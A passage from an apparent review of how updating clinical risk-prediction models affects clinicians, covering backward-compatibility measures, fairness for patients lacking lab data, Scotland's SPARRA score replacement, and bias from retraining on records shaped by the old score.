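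p₀ is her starting belief, S is the number of cases it is worth, and c and f are the AI's correct and incorrect answers since then. Suppose she starts out 80% confident and her belief is worth ten cases. One correct answer should raise it to 82%, and one incorrect answer should lower it to 73%.

On average, participants' ratings moved about half as far as the ideal learner's. Biswas and colleagues found that the ratings that did change moved about 95% as far. They warn that this doesn't show that people learn almost ideally, because it leaves out every trial in which the rating stayed the same. However, people may learn something without changing their rating. In the example above, a correct answer should change the rating by less than two points, and many people wouldn't bother to move a slider for such a small change.

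The study doesn't describe any change of model, but the formula helps explain why an update could mislead an experienced user. If a doctor is 95% confident in a score and her belief is worth 100 cases, one error should lower her confidence only to 94%. A newer colleague with the same confidence but a belief worth ten cases should drop to 86%. The experienced doctor's slow response makes sense while the model stays the same, but after an update many of her 100 cases may no longer be relevant.

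A notice that the model had been updated could help a doctor even if it didn't say which patients were affected. It would give her a reason to put less weight on her past experience with the model and pay more attention to new errors. Without a notice, even an ideal learner who assumed that the model hadn't changed would take a long time to lose confidence in it. This fits Hatherley's expectation that update opacity will be worst for users who knew the old version well.

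### Why doctors might respond differently

Almost all the participants in these experiments were members of the public recruited online, and the experienced portrait users were not clinicians either. Doctors might respond more strongly to changes in a model's explanations, because in Wang and Yin's experiments participants' stated trust changed only in the loan tasks, where they had some relevant knowledge. Doctors might also be better at catching new errors, or more inclined to ignore the score and rely on their own judgement.

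An experiment with doctors would be practical. Researchers could give them summaries of past patients, reveal after each decision whether the patient came back, and switch the model halfway through. This would avoid the month-long wait for outcomes, but it would also make the score much easier to learn than it is on a ward. A second group could receive outcomes for only some patients, in a later session, to show how much doctors still learn under more realistic conditions.

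### Stated trust, reliance and team performance

No experiment measured all three outcomes after an update that introduced new errors.

| Experiment | Stated trust | Reliance | Team performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bansal and colleagues: box-sorting game | Not reported | Not reported separately from the score | Fell after the incompatible update, rose after compatible ones |
| Wang and Yin: mushrooms and loans | Shifted with the model's reasons in the loan tasks only | No reliable change | Not a reported outcome |
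| Mohanty and colleagues: portraits | New model rated more accurate | More matches declared, fewer results viewed | More correct matches found, about the same share of declared matches correct |
| Solomon and colleagues: agent on a grid | Agent rated 3.6 out of 7 with the most revealing demonstrations, 3.1 with only a notice | People with the most revealing demonstrations were the most willing to let the agent play for them | Same group ended up with the best agents |

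In these experiments, stated trust was a poor measure of reliance. Participants in the loan experiment changed their opinion of the model but not how often they adopted its advice. Those in the portrait experiment changed how they worked when the model changed, even though they couldn't tell that it had. A questionnaire would have misrepresented the update's effect on behaviour in both cases, and the interviews with clinicians have the same weakness.

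Team performance fell only in the box-sorting game. The portrait participants could examine each face themselves, so a better model gave them better candidates to choose from. In the game, players had to accept or reject advice they couldn't check, and many had learned a clear rule that no longer held after the update. A doctor who uses a readmission score as a second opinion is more like the portrait participants, while one who follows it without checking for certain groups of patients is more like a player who had learned the rule.

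## Retraining studies on patient records

In the box-sorting game, the researchers set how many new errors the update would introduce. Researchers can estimate how many a real update might introduce by testing it on stored patient records, where the outcomes are already known.

### Counting whose prediction changes

A typical study splits the records of past patients into three groups. The researchers train the old model on the first group and the new model on the second, which is usually larger or more recent. They then run both models on the third group, which was not used to train either one, and compare each prediction with whether the patient was readmitted.

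Suppose the third group contains 1,000 discharges, with these results:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model right | 600 | 80 |
| Old model wrong | 120 | 200 |

Accuracy rises from 68% to 72%, a net gain of 40 correct predictions among 1,000 patients. But the prediction changes for 200 patients, correcting 120 errors and introducing 80 new ones. The compatibility score, which is the share of the old model's correct predictions that the new model also gets right, is 600/680, or 0.88.

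No clinicians take part in these studies. They count the new errors a doctor could encounter, which would be 80 here, but a doctor might catch some of them or might never have relied on the old model for those patients.

### From 200 cases to 5,000

Bansal and colleagues ran a test like this in 2019, alongside their game. They trained an old model on 200 cases and a new one on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. The models predicted whether a patient would die in hospital, whether a convicted person would reoffend, and whether a borrower would fail to repay.

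| Task | Type of model | Old AUC | New AUC | Compatibility score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital death | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Hospital death | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Credit | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

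AUC rose in every row, but the new models got many cases wrong that the old ones had got right. The worst result was for logistic regression predicting hospital death, where the new model was wrong for 60% of the patients the old one had predicted correctly.

A score that low limits how accurate the new model can be. Its correct predictions are of two kinds: those the old model also got right, and old errors that it has fixed. If the old model's accuracy is a, the first kind makes up 0.4a of all cases. The second can't exceed 1 − a, the share that the old model got wrong. The new model's accuracy is therefore at most:

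0.4a + (1 − a) = 1 − 0.6a

If the old model was right for 80% of patients, the new one was right for no more than 52%. The two models can't both have been more than 62.5% accurate. (This treats the averages over 500 runs as if they came from a single pair of models.)

The higher AUC therefore didn't guarantee accurate yes-or-no advice, which also depends on the threshold. For example, an old model trained on 200 cases might predict that nearly everyone will survive, which is right for most patients. The new model might rank patients better but overestimate their risk, and so wrongly predict death for many survivors. Raising its threshold would then remove most of the new errors. The workshop paper doesn't report the accuracies or thresholds, so this explanation is a guess.

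These figures probably overstate what a hospital would see, because 200 cases is very few. A hospital rebuilding a readmission score would normally have thousands of discharges for both versions. When Srivastava and colleagues trained credit models on identical data, the loss was about 5.5% to 9%, compared with 34% or more in the credit rows above.

### A penalty for new errors

Ordinary training takes no account of the old model. It gives each patient a loss, which is larger the less probability the model gave to what actually happened, and adjusts the model to make the total loss small. If p is that probability, the usual loss is:

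L = −log p

Bansal and colleagues add a second term, which they call dissonance:

L_c = L + λ · D

D equals L if the old model was right about the patient and 0 if it was wrong. The weight λ sets how much a new error matters. Suppose a patient was readmitted and the new model gave her a 30% risk, so that L is 1.20, using natural logarithms. If λ is 2, the total loss, L + λD, is 3.61 if the old model had correctly flagged her and 1.20 if it had missed her.

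A developer can train a series of models with different values of λ and plot each one's performance against its compatibility score. On all three tasks, the curve for logistic regression was fairly flat at first, so developers could gain some compatibility while losing little performance. Further along the curve, each gain in compatibility reduced performance more.

The researchers also tried two penalties that pushed the new model to copy the old one's probabilities, either for every patient or only for those the old model got right. Both did worse than the new-error penalty. The first makes the new model copy the old one's mistakes, and the second still ties it to poorly calibrated probabilities. If the old model gave a readmitted patient a 55% risk, a copying penalty pulls the new model's estimate towards 55%, while the new-error penalty sets no upper limit on it.

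The new-error penalty disadvantages some patients in a way that overall accuracy may not show. It raises the weight of patients the old model got right, which lowers the relative weight of those it got wrong. If the old readmission score kept missing younger patients with kidney disease, training with a large λ would put less emphasis on correcting those misses.

### Tailoring the penalty to one user

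The penalty is the same for all new errors, but only those on elderly patients harmed the hypothetical readmission doctor. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, tried giving more weight to the cases a particular user deals with. In their example, a doctor specializes in moles on the face, and an update raises a skin-cancer model's accuracy from 70% to 90% overall but lowers it to 60% on faces.

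Their training objective combines four sets of cases:

(1 − λ)(w₁ · all cases + w₂ · the user's cases) + λ(w₃ · all cases the old model got right + w₄ · the user's cases the old model got right)

Each w is 0 or 1. Setting w₁ and w₃ to 1 and the others to 0 gives a version of the original method, with no tailoring. The researchers tried this and eight other combinations for each user, then chose the one that did best on a part of the user's history kept out of training. They judged each combination by the area under the curve of performance against compatibility.

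In the first experiment, which predicted whether students would answer a question correctly, tailoring increased this area by an average of 22.7%. Among the ten students listed, the median gain was about 10%, but one gain was 307%, and three students had slightly worse results than without tailoring. Gains tended to be larger for students whose data differed more from everyone else's. Tailoring to groups, such as defendants of the same race in a reoffending dataset, helped less.

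The "users" in this experiment were the students whose answers the model predicted. Nobody was taking the model's advice, so the experiment didn't test whether a person would make better decisions. The gains show only that a developer can protect a chosen set of cases. The method also assumes that a user's future cases will resemble past ones.

If a hospital tailored its readmission score to each doctor, the ward doctor, the nurse and the discharge planner could each see a different risk for the same patient. Tailoring the score to a patient group would avoid this. A hospital that knew its staff relied on the score mainly for elderly patients could weight new errors on those patients more heavily, and everyone would still see the same score for a given patient.

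### Comparing the order of patients

The compatibility score needs a threshold, but a hospital may not use a fixed one. If its nurses can make 20 calls a day, they may simply start at the top of the list. Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, propose a measure for this situation. It looks at pairs made up of one patient who had the outcome and one who didn't. Of the pairs that the old model put in the right order, it gives the share that the new model also puts in the right order:

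C^R = pairs both models order correctly / pairs the old model orders correctly

An invented example with four patients shows how it works.

| Patient | Readmitted | Old risk | New risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Yes | 40% | 25% |
| Ben | Yes | 20% | 35% |
| Carla | No | 30% | 30% |
| Dev | No | 10% | 10% |

There are four pairs. The old model correctly ranks Ana above Carla, Ana above Dev, and Ben above Dev, but wrongly ranks Ben below Carla, so its AUC is 3/4, or 0.75. The new model correctly ranks Ben above Carla but wrongly ranks Ana below Carla, so its AUC is also 0.75. It keeps two of the old model's three correct pairs, which gives a rank-based score of 0.67. If the hospital can help two patients, switching to the new model gives Ana's place to Ben, even though the AUC is the same.

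The threshold-based score for the same update depends on the threshold chosen. At 15%, both models flag Ana, Ben and Carla, so the score is 1. At 28%, the old model is right about Ana and Dev, and the new model is right about Ben and Dev, so the score is 0.5.

Like AUC, the rank-based score is unaffected when an update halves every patient's predicted risk. Ötles and colleagues therefore suggest using the threshold-based score for tools that send an alert above a set risk, and their own rank-based score for tools that help staff rank patients. By that reasoning, the threshold-based score would suit the purple dots at La Crosse, and the rank-based score would suit a nurse's call list.

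The AUCs of the two models set a minimum for the rank-based score. If neither model is worse than guessing and the new one is at least as good as the old, then:

C^R ≥ (old AUC + new AUC − 1) / old AUC

In the 2019 test on hospital deaths, the threshold-based compatibility score was only 0.40. But the old model's AUC was 0.68 and the new model's was 0.77, so the new model must have kept at least 66% of the old model's correct orderings of patient pairs. This makes it more likely that much of the incompatibility came from where the thresholds fell.

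### Training for a stable order

Ötles and colleagues also built their measure into training. Training improves a model in small steps, and a count of correct pairs is no guide to the next step because it changes only when two patients swap places. The researchers replaced each right-or-wrong count with a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 as the gap between the two patients' risks grows in the right direction. With C̃ standing for the smoothed score, the new model minimizes:

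α · ordinary loss + (1 − α)(1 − C̃)

They tested this on the records of 8,577 intensive-care patients, using models that predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of a stay. They trained the old model on 1,000 patients and the new ones on 5,000, compared them on the other 2,577, and repeated this 40 times. To make the comparison fair, they produced 150 updates with ordinary training each time and chose the one with the best combination of AUC and compatibility.

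Ötles and colleagues set α to 0.5 and gave AUC and compatibility equal weight when choosing the final model. Its rank-based score was 0.966, compared with 0.947 for ordinary training, a gain of 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.035). The update reversed 3.4% of correct pairs, about a third fewer than the 5.3% reversed with ordinary training. AUC changed by −0.009 (interval −0.030 to 0.011). The researchers describe this as no loss of performance, but the interval includes drops large enough to matter to most developers.

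The gain also means that the new model fixes fewer of the old model's errors, which the AUC alone doesn't reveal. A new model's AUC counts both the pairs it still ranks correctly and the old errors it fixes. If two updates have the same AUC, the one that keeps more of the old model's correct pairs must therefore fix fewer old errors, by the same number. If the old model had an AUC of 0.75, the published averages imply about 14 fewer new errors and about 23 fewer fixes per 1,000 pairs than with ordinary training.

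Whether that is a good exchange depends on the doctors using the tool. If a doctor has learned the old ranking well, a new error may do more harm than an unfixed old one, because she already allows for the old error. For a doctor with no clear picture of the score, which seems more common with readmissions, both kinds of error matter equally, so the update that makes fewer errors in total would be better.

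Ötles and colleagues did not test the measure with clinicians. They acknowledge that they don't know how it relates to users' mental models or what would count as a good score.

### Retraining again and again

Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, studied a model through repeated retraining. The model predicted whether a person would have more than three episodes of severe high blood sugar in a week. They used four datasets on people under 20 with type 1 diabetes, covering 496 participants and about 11,300 weeks of glucose readings.

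The researchers split each dataset into six chronological batches and compared four policies: never retraining, retraining on only the latest batch, retraining on a random subset of past data, and retraining on all past data. They used logistic regression because it was the most stable of the four methods they had tried.

The table gives their averages across datasets. Each gap is the difference between two groups in the share of truly high-risk weeks that the model caught. Arbitrariness reflects how often models retrained on random resamples of the same data disagree about the same case. The ranges arise because the researchers analyzed each characteristic separately.

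| Policy | AUC | Gap by sex | Gap by age | Gap by caregiver's education | Gap by income | Arbitrariness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never retrain | 0.59–0.62 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.10–0.11 |
| Latest batch | 0.60–0.61 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Random subset | 0.64–0.65 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.09–0.10 |
| All past data | 0.64–0.65 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.07–0.08 |

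Retraining on all past data gave the most stable predictions and tied for the best AUC. Bilionis and colleagues conclude that retraining on the latest batch alone consistently widened the gaps between groups. Their averages only partly support this, because that policy had the smallest average gap by sex. Never retraining the model gave the largest gaps by sex and by education.

From one retraining to the next, 0% to 7% of predictions switched between high and low risk. These models had AUCs close to those of many readmission scores, so the range is a rough guide to what a hospital might expect. At 7%, 70 patients in every 1,000 would gain or lose a high-risk flag. If accuracy stayed the same, 35 of those changes would correct old errors and 35 would be new errors.

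A flip rate of 7% may understate how much an update can change predictions. The researchers also compared different models that performed almost equally well at the same stage, and pairs of these disagreed on about 20% to 32% of predictions. Retraining the same kind of model on a growing dataset reuses most of the old data, which probably keeps the flip rate low. A developer who switches to a different but equally good model could change far more predictions without any visible change in AUC.

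Predictions were less stable for some groups. They flipped in more than a fifth of the retraining steps for 5.4% of participants from lower-income households, compared with 3.6% of those from higher-income ones. If the two groups were of equal size, that is about 13 people compared with nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap by age was larger, at 4.2% of older participants and 1.3% of younger ones. The published measures of instability are also hard to reconcile, because one passage gives 31.9% as the average share of people with low consistency, while the figures for the separate groups are all between about 9% and 17%.

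Bilionis and colleagues then had the model withhold predictions for cases unlike any in its training data. The method measured how far each new case was from the most similar past ones and withheld predictions for the most distant, up to a limit such as 5% of cases. In several datasets, the withheld cases included many of the unstable ones, so the method removed some predictions that were likely to flip. It didn't reliably improve accuracy or narrow the gaps for every group. It also affected income groups unevenly, with 8.4% of people from lower-income households losing more than a tenth of their weekly predictions, compared with 5.3% from higher-income ones.

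Withholding a readmission score would help only if the doctor's own judgement was better than the score. At Parkland, the model did no worse than the doctors on patients the doctors were unsure about, so withholding scores for difficult patients might help little there. But unusual patients and difficult patients aren't always the same, and the Parkland study didn't look at unusual patients separately.

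### New information about only some patients

Many updates add a source of data that exists for only some patients. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to the patients without the new data. They used 78,475 visits to an American emergency department and made each prediction three hours after the patient arrived. The old model used information from triage and bedside monitors. The update added blood tests and other laboratory results, which 83% of patients had by the three-hour point.

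Retraining alone changes some patients' predicted risk, so the researchers compared this update with a model retrained on the same newer data but with the old inputs. In their main experiment, both models predicted whether the patient would be admitted to hospital, and each flagged the 20% of visits with its highest risk scores.

The laboratory results improved the model overall. AUC was 0.802, compared with 0.767 for the retrain, and the list included 38.4% of all admitted patients instead of 35.9%. However, it included only 4.2% of admitted patients with no laboratory results, compared with 18.8% after the retrain. A typical test set had 889 of these patients, and the retrain flagged about 167 of them while the update flagged about 38. For each patient without results that the update dropped, it flagged about three more admitted patients with results.

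The update changed the order in which the model ranked untested patients. The linear model could still compare them using only the old information, but it now weighted that information differently. The weight on age fell from 0.55 to 0.41, probably because older patients were more likely to have been tested and the test results now carried some of the information that age had provided.

Suppose, for example, that heart rate has a weight of 0.40 both before and after the update. One untested patient is a standard deviation older than average and has an average heart rate, so her score drops from 0.55 to 0.41. Another is of average age with a heart rate 1.2 standard deviations above average, so his score stays at 0.48. He now ranks above her, although neither has any new measurements. In the study, the update reversed 5.7% of the untested pairs that the old model had ordered correctly, compared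 with 4.0% for the retrain.

Second, untested patients as a group ranked below tested ones, because patients without tests are usually at lower risk and the model had learned this pattern. When the researchers gave the model data on whether each patient had been tested, but not the results, the list included 9.6% of the untested patients who were admitted. When they replaced the results with random numbers and did not indicate who had been tested, the figure stayed at 18.7%.

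Of the visits without test results, 22.7% ended in admission. The retrained model had predicted 33.9% and the updated model 26.7%, so the update was better calibrated on average for the group that lost its alerts. However, it was no better at telling which untested patients were at high risk. A doctor who was used to seeing certain untested patients on the list would see them disappear, with nothing in their records to explain it. This is a concrete case of Hatherley's update opacity.

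Siddappa and colleagues then tried to protect the untested patients, including with the training penalty from Ötles and colleagues.

| Method | AUC | Correct pairs reversed, untested patients | Admitted untested patients caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrain on old inputs | 0.767 | 4.0% | 18.8% |
| Update with laboratory results | 0.802 | 5.7% | 4.2% |
| Update with the rank-based penalty | 0.785 | 1.2% | 13.5% |
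| Old model's score for untested patients, new score for the rest | 0.798 | 0% | 13.9% |
| Old model kept fixed, with laboratory results added on top | 0.797 | 0% | 7.3% |
| Update with separate thresholds for tested and untested patients | 0.802 | 5.7% | 18.7% |

The two methods that kept the untested patients in exactly their old order still dropped many of them from the list, because tested patients moved above them. High compatibility within a group of patients therefore doesn't protect the group's share of help when places are limited. In a slightly different version of the test, the rank-based penalty also reduced the share of old errors among untested pairs that the update fixed, by 8.6 percentage points.

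Separate thresholds worked best. The researchers kept the new scores but gave untested patients the same share of the list as they had after the retrain. The list still caught 38.1% of all admitted patients. The fix was incomplete for Black patients without results, because the list caught only 11.7% of them, compared with 14.2% after the retrain. Someone also has to choose the share, and copying the old one preserves any unfairness in it.

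The researchers recorded their predictions, then repeated the test on 100,000 visits at a second hospital. The share of admitted untested patients who were flagged fell from 22.6% to 4.9%, and separate thresholds brought it back to 22.4%. Models built from decision trees showed little of the extra reshuffling but dropped just as many untested patients from the list. Because a loss of this size appeared at two hospitals and with two types of model, it is unlikely to be a quirk of one dataset.

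The clinical meaning of this result is less certain. Doctors may order tests because they already expect to admit a patient, so the update may partly be predicting their plans. When the researchers predicted intensive care or death instead, a list of the riskiest 5% of patients included 22.7% of the untested patients who became critically ill, down from 30.7%. This drop is in the same direction as the earlier result, but each test set had only about 24 such patients, so the difference is about two people. Adding the text of chest X-ray reports didn't improve the predictions, and it changed almost nothing for patients without an X-ray.

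Readmission scores could have the same problem. Suppose a hospital adds a questionnaire about life at home, and nurses complete it for most patients but seldom for those who leave at the weekend. If patients with a completed form are readmitted more often, weekend patients could move down the call list, including those who live alone.

### Compatibility between versions of a readmission score

The clinical outcomes in these studies were death, intensive care, admission from the emergency department and high blood sugar. None of the studies compared two versions of a readmission score, and no published study appears to have measured compatibility between such versions.

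The existing AUC figures for readmission models allow a very wide range of rank-based scores. If the Australian hospital replaced LACE (AUC 0.61) with the best of the other models that Sharma and colleagues tried (AUC 0.63), the minimum score would be 0.24/0.61, or 0.39. The new model could reverse up to 61% of the pairs that LACE had ordered correctly and still have the higher AUC. If the two orderings shared nothing beyond their accuracy, the new model would keep about 63% of those pairs in the correct order. Real versions use much of the same information, so they would probably keep more.

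A hospital with a year of stored discharges could make this measurement in an afternoon by running both versions of the tool on the same patients and counting the changes. Researchers who have already tested several scores on one set of patients may have most of the data they need. Sharma and colleagues tested scores this way in Australia, and Staples and colleagues did so with variants of LACE in British Columbia.

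## Risk scores replaced while in service

Tests on stored records show whose prediction an update would change, but not what happens once doctors act on the new predictions. Scotland's SPARRA score, which the health service has used since 2006, is a case closer to practice. In 2024 the score's developers published a detailed comparison of the version family doctors were using and its machine-learning replacement.

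### Who receives a SPARRA score

SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission) is a tool for predicting a person's risk of an emergency hospital stay over the next twelve months, according to Public Health Scotland's *Scottish Individuals at Risk of Readmission and Admission (SPARRA) report* (2023). The agency calculates a score from 1 to 99 every month for about 80% of the population. General practitioners (GPs) can look up their patients' scores once they have approval to see the data.

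Despite its name, SPARRA differs from a 30-day readmission score. It predicts risk over a year and can include patients who have not been in hospital recently, or ever. GPs use it to choose whom to help before their health breaks down, while a readmission score goes to staff planning a discharge. Experience with SPARRA is therefore only indirect evidence about readmission tools, although changing versions raises much the same problems for both.

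GPs once had an incentive to review patients with scores between 40 and 60, according to *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics* (Thoma, Rogers and colleagues, 2024). The aim was to find people GPs didn't already know were at high risk. If an updated version of the score moved a patient from 58 to 63, she would drop out of the review even though her predicted risk had gone up.

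### From version 3 to version 4

According to *SPARRA Made Easy*, the Scottish Government's guide for health and social care staff, the SPARRA score began covering people of all ages in January 2009. Version 3 followed in 2012. Its developers fitted it once and never changed its weights, so GPs had more than ten years to get used to it.

*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes the replacement, version 4. The researchers built it using records of about 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018.

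| | Version 3 | Version 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | Emergency admission within 12 months | Emergency admission or death within 12 months |
| Type of model | Four regressions for overlapping groups, such as under-16s and over-75s; patients in two groups get the higher score | A weighted mix of models built from decision trees |
| Inputs | Mostly divided into ranges by hand | More detail, including days since the last emergency admission and 30 patterns of diagnoses and prescriptions |
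| AUC | 0.781 | 0.799 |

The change of outcome alters what the score means. A model trained only on emergency admissions could treat a death at home as a good result if the patient never went into hospital. Liley and colleagues chose to count such deaths as bad outcomes. They accept that very old or terminally ill people may now get high scores even when their GP would look after them at home, but they expect little harm because GPs already know that these patients are at high risk. Deaths without an earlier admission that year made up 5% of the events in their data.

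The gain in AUC is small, but the improvement looks larger among the people ranked at highest risk. Of the 50,000 people each version ranked highest, version 4's list included about 4,000 more who went on to have an event. Liley and colleagues also estimate that, if one admission in five is avoidable, GPs using version 4 would need to help about 1,500 fewer people to prevent 3,000 admissions.

The comparison probably favors version 4 somewhat. It counts deaths, which version 3 was never trained to predict. GPs were also acting on version 3 during the years in question, so any admission they prevented would count against it.

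For a GP, out-of-date patient data may be a bigger problem than an out-of-date model. Liley and colleagues trained a model on data up to May 2014 and tested it at five later dates, the last in May 2017. When they recalculated each person's score from fresh records, the model did as well at the end as at the beginning. When they kept the original scores, accuracy slowly fell, and by more than the difference between versions 3 and 4. A GP using scores that are two or three years old could therefore lose more accuracy than she would gain from the new version. Both the test and the records used to train version 4 predate the Covid-19 pandemic, and Liley and colleagues say that the pandemic's effects still need checking.

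### Which patients moved

The two versions gave similar scores to most people but very different ones to some. Where the scores differed by more than 10 percentage points, version 4 was better calibrated. Unlike version 3, version 4 took account of patterns of diagnoses and prescriptions linked to skin disease. For about one person in 230, such a pattern contributed more than 2 percentage points to the version 4 score, about as much as age contributes for an average 75-year-old. Version 4 was better calibrated for these people too.

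The published figures also imply that version 4 replaced at least 4,000 of the 50,000 names on the high-risk list, because it found 4,000 more patients with events in a list of the same length. The true number is probably much higher, since some of the dropped patients will have had events and some of the new ones won't. For example, if 70% of the new patients and 50% of the dropped ones had events, version 4 would have replaced 20,000 names.

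Given the two AUCs, the rank-based compatibility score is at least 0.74, meaning that version 4 correctly ordered at least 74% of the patient pairs that version 3 had ordered correctly. The actual share is probably much higher, because the two versions' scores are highly correlated.

Version 4 generally had a higher AUC than version 3 in every group that Liley and colleagues examined, whether they divided people by age, area deprivation, or version 3's own four groups. SPARRA therefore differs from the example of the hypothetical readmission doctor, whose new model was better overall but worse for elderly patients. A GP could still see new errors in individual patients' scores.

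A GP would also find it hard to recognize the change, because SPARRA scores move every month as new prescriptions and hospital visits reach the record. Liley and colleagues also found that very high scores tend not to last. If a patient's score rises from 35 to 50 in the month of the update, her GP can't tell whether the rise comes from worsening health or from the new model. This is an example of what Hatherley calls update opacity, and the routine changes in scores make it harder to notice.

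### Whether GPs have version 4

In October 2024, Liley and colleagues wrote that Public Health Scotland would introduce version 4 nationwide. That December, Thoma and colleagues expected it to be in service by the end of the year. *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*, an undated project page from the Vallejos Group, which developed the model, describes the launch as coming soon. Because all three describe a future launch, they can't show how GPs respond to the new version.

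The version that reaches GPs will differ slightly from the one in the published tests. Liley and colleagues developed the model in a secure computing environment and couldn't take the trained model out because it might reveal details about patients, so they had to retrain it elsewhere, with different software versions and a different split of the data. They then compared the two models' AUC and calibration.

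Neither check would show whether the two SPARRA models gave the same patients the highest risk scores. The models share much of their data and each averages many separate models, so they probably disagree less than the credit models that Srivastava and colleagues trained on identical data. But a subgroup result from the published version may not hold exactly for the version in use.

For the earlier versions, *SPARRA Made Easy* explained plainly to staff what the data were for and answered common questions. The plans for version 4 seem to focus more on delivery. HDR UK, a national institute for health data research, says GPs will receive the predictions automatically. Automatic delivery could affect GPs' reliance on the score more than any change in the model, because a GP who never looked up version 3 might start seeing version 4. Anyone comparing GPs' behaviour before and after the launch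 would then have to separate the effects of the new model and the new delivery.

Liley and colleagues plan to use GPs' feedback to improve how they present the results, perhaps with dashboards. They compared the accuracy of the two versions but didn't report how much GPs trusted version 3 or how often they acted on it. SPARRA has no alert for a GP to override, so researchers would need other measures, such as how many practices open the scores each month and how many high-scoring patients get a care plan. They must collect these before the launch, because they can't reconstruct later how GPs used the old version.

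### How a useful score misleads its successor

Version 4's developers also had to learn from the records of patients whose GPs had already seen version 3's scores, a problem that better software can't solve. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) explain in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* how this can make a new score dangerous.

Suppose 100 patients each have a 40% risk of admission without extra help. GPs help anyone with a score of 30% or more, and the help cuts the risk to 20%.

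| Stage | Score these patients get | Help | Admissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No score in use | None | No | 40 |
| Old score in use | 40% | Yes | 20 |
| Retrained score in use | 20% | No | 40 |

A model retrained on records from the second stage estimates such patients' risk at 20%, which was accurate while they were getting help. Once the retrained score replaces the old one, they fall below the threshold, the help stops and their risk goes back to 40%.

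A test on stored records would miss the mistake and would even favour the new model. In those records, 80 of the 100 patients stayed out of hospital. The old score had flagged all 100, so it looks wrong about 80 of them, while the new score looks wrong about only 20. The studies that compare two versions on past patients have the same problem wherever doctors were already acting on a score.

In the notation of the 2020 paper, Y is 1 if the patient has an emergency admission and 0 if not, and X is what the record contains about her. The old score, ρ₀, estimates the average of Y for patients with that record:

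ρ₀(X) ≈ E[Y | X]

The retrained score, ρ₁, estimates something else:

ρ₁(X) ≈ E[Y | X, do(ρ₀(X))]

The "do" term means that doctors have received the old score and can act on it. The second formula is correct only while doctors keep getting that score, so it stops being correct when the score is replaced.

The paper draws a simple parallel with flu vaccination. A country vaccinates widely because the risk of flu is high, flu becomes rare, and anyone reassessing the risk from recent figures could conclude that vaccination is unnecessary. The paper also describes a drug that raises the risk of emergency admission. The old score gives the drug a high weight, so doctors take patients off it. The developers of the next score use prescriptions from before the doctors stepped in and admissions from afterwards, so the drug looks safer than it is.

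Here, what a GP learned from the old score could protect her patients, unlike in the example from Bansal and colleagues, where the doctor's old rule harmed patients. A GP who had learned from version 3 which patients need a visit, and kept visiting them whatever their new score, would prevent the extra 20 admissions. The case managers at Duke, who stopped looking at their score once they knew what to look for, might do the same. A GP is most exposed to the bias if she relies only on the current score to decide which patients to help.

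### How large the bias could be in Scotland

The size of the bias depends on how many admissions GPs prevented because of version 3. Liley and colleagues couldn't measure this because the score was available across the country, so they had no comparable patients without it.

Version 3's calibration is rough evidence of whether GPs' responses to the score reduced admissions. If GPs had prevented a large share of the admissions it predicted, its predictions should have been clearly too high by 2016. Thoma and colleagues found that its predictions from May 2016 were generally well calibrated in every group they looked at. The simplest reading is that GPs' responses had changed the overall admission figures very little. However, a general rise in emergency admissions could have hidden a real benefit, and so could the inclusion of deaths in the study's outcome.

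The versions' calibration differed most among patients with an actual risk of about 50%, in the middle of the band that GPs had an incentive to review. If version 3 overestimated risk there, successful reviews might be the reason. A model made of four simple regressions could also be wrong in that range for reasons unrelated to GPs.

### When the cycle repeats

Repeatedly retraining a score on records affected by its own use can make it swing back and forth. In the example with 100 patients, the first score is 40%, the second is 20%, and the third, trained on patients who no longer got help, is 40% again. Patients with the same record would get help only under alternate versions.

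The 2020 paper shows that the scores may instead settle at a stable value. Suppose doctors give more help to patients with higher scores, so that each percentage point of predicted risk cuts the real risk by half a point. A patient whose risk would be 40% without help then has a real risk of 40% minus half her score.

| Version | Score | Risk after the help it prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
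| 2 | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 27.5% |
| Eventually | 26.7% | 26.7% |

The final score is perfectly calibrated because it correctly predicts the patient's risk after doctors respond to it, so a hospital checking calibration would find no problem. But she gets less help than under the first version, and her risk is 26.7% instead of 20%. Another patient might have the same score because her risk is 26.7% with or without help. A doctor could not tell from the scores that stopping help would harm only the first patient.

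The 2020 paper proves that better modelling can make the results worse. A crude retrained model might miss the effect of the help and leave these patients' scores near 40%, while a more accurate one would learn from the records to score them at 20%. The proof uses a simplified model of doctors' behaviour, in which a higher score always brings more help, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

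### Holding some patients out

One remedy is to leave some patients without a score. Doctors treat these patients as usual, and the developers train the next version on their records, which the old score hasn't affected. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* points out that choosing these patients at random would also create something like a clinical trial, because the developers could compare patients with and without scores to see whether the score helps.

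The patients held out lose whatever benefit the score would have brought them. In the running example, each one's risk is 40% instead of 20%. The table shows how the total harm grows with the number held out, and how precisely the developers could then estimate the risk of patients like these.

| Patients held out | Extra admissions expected | Estimated risk without help (95% margin) |
| --- | --- | --- |
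| 10 | 2 | 40%, give or take 30 points |
| 100 | 20 | 40%, give or take 10 points |
| 1,000 | 200 | 40%, give or take 3 points |

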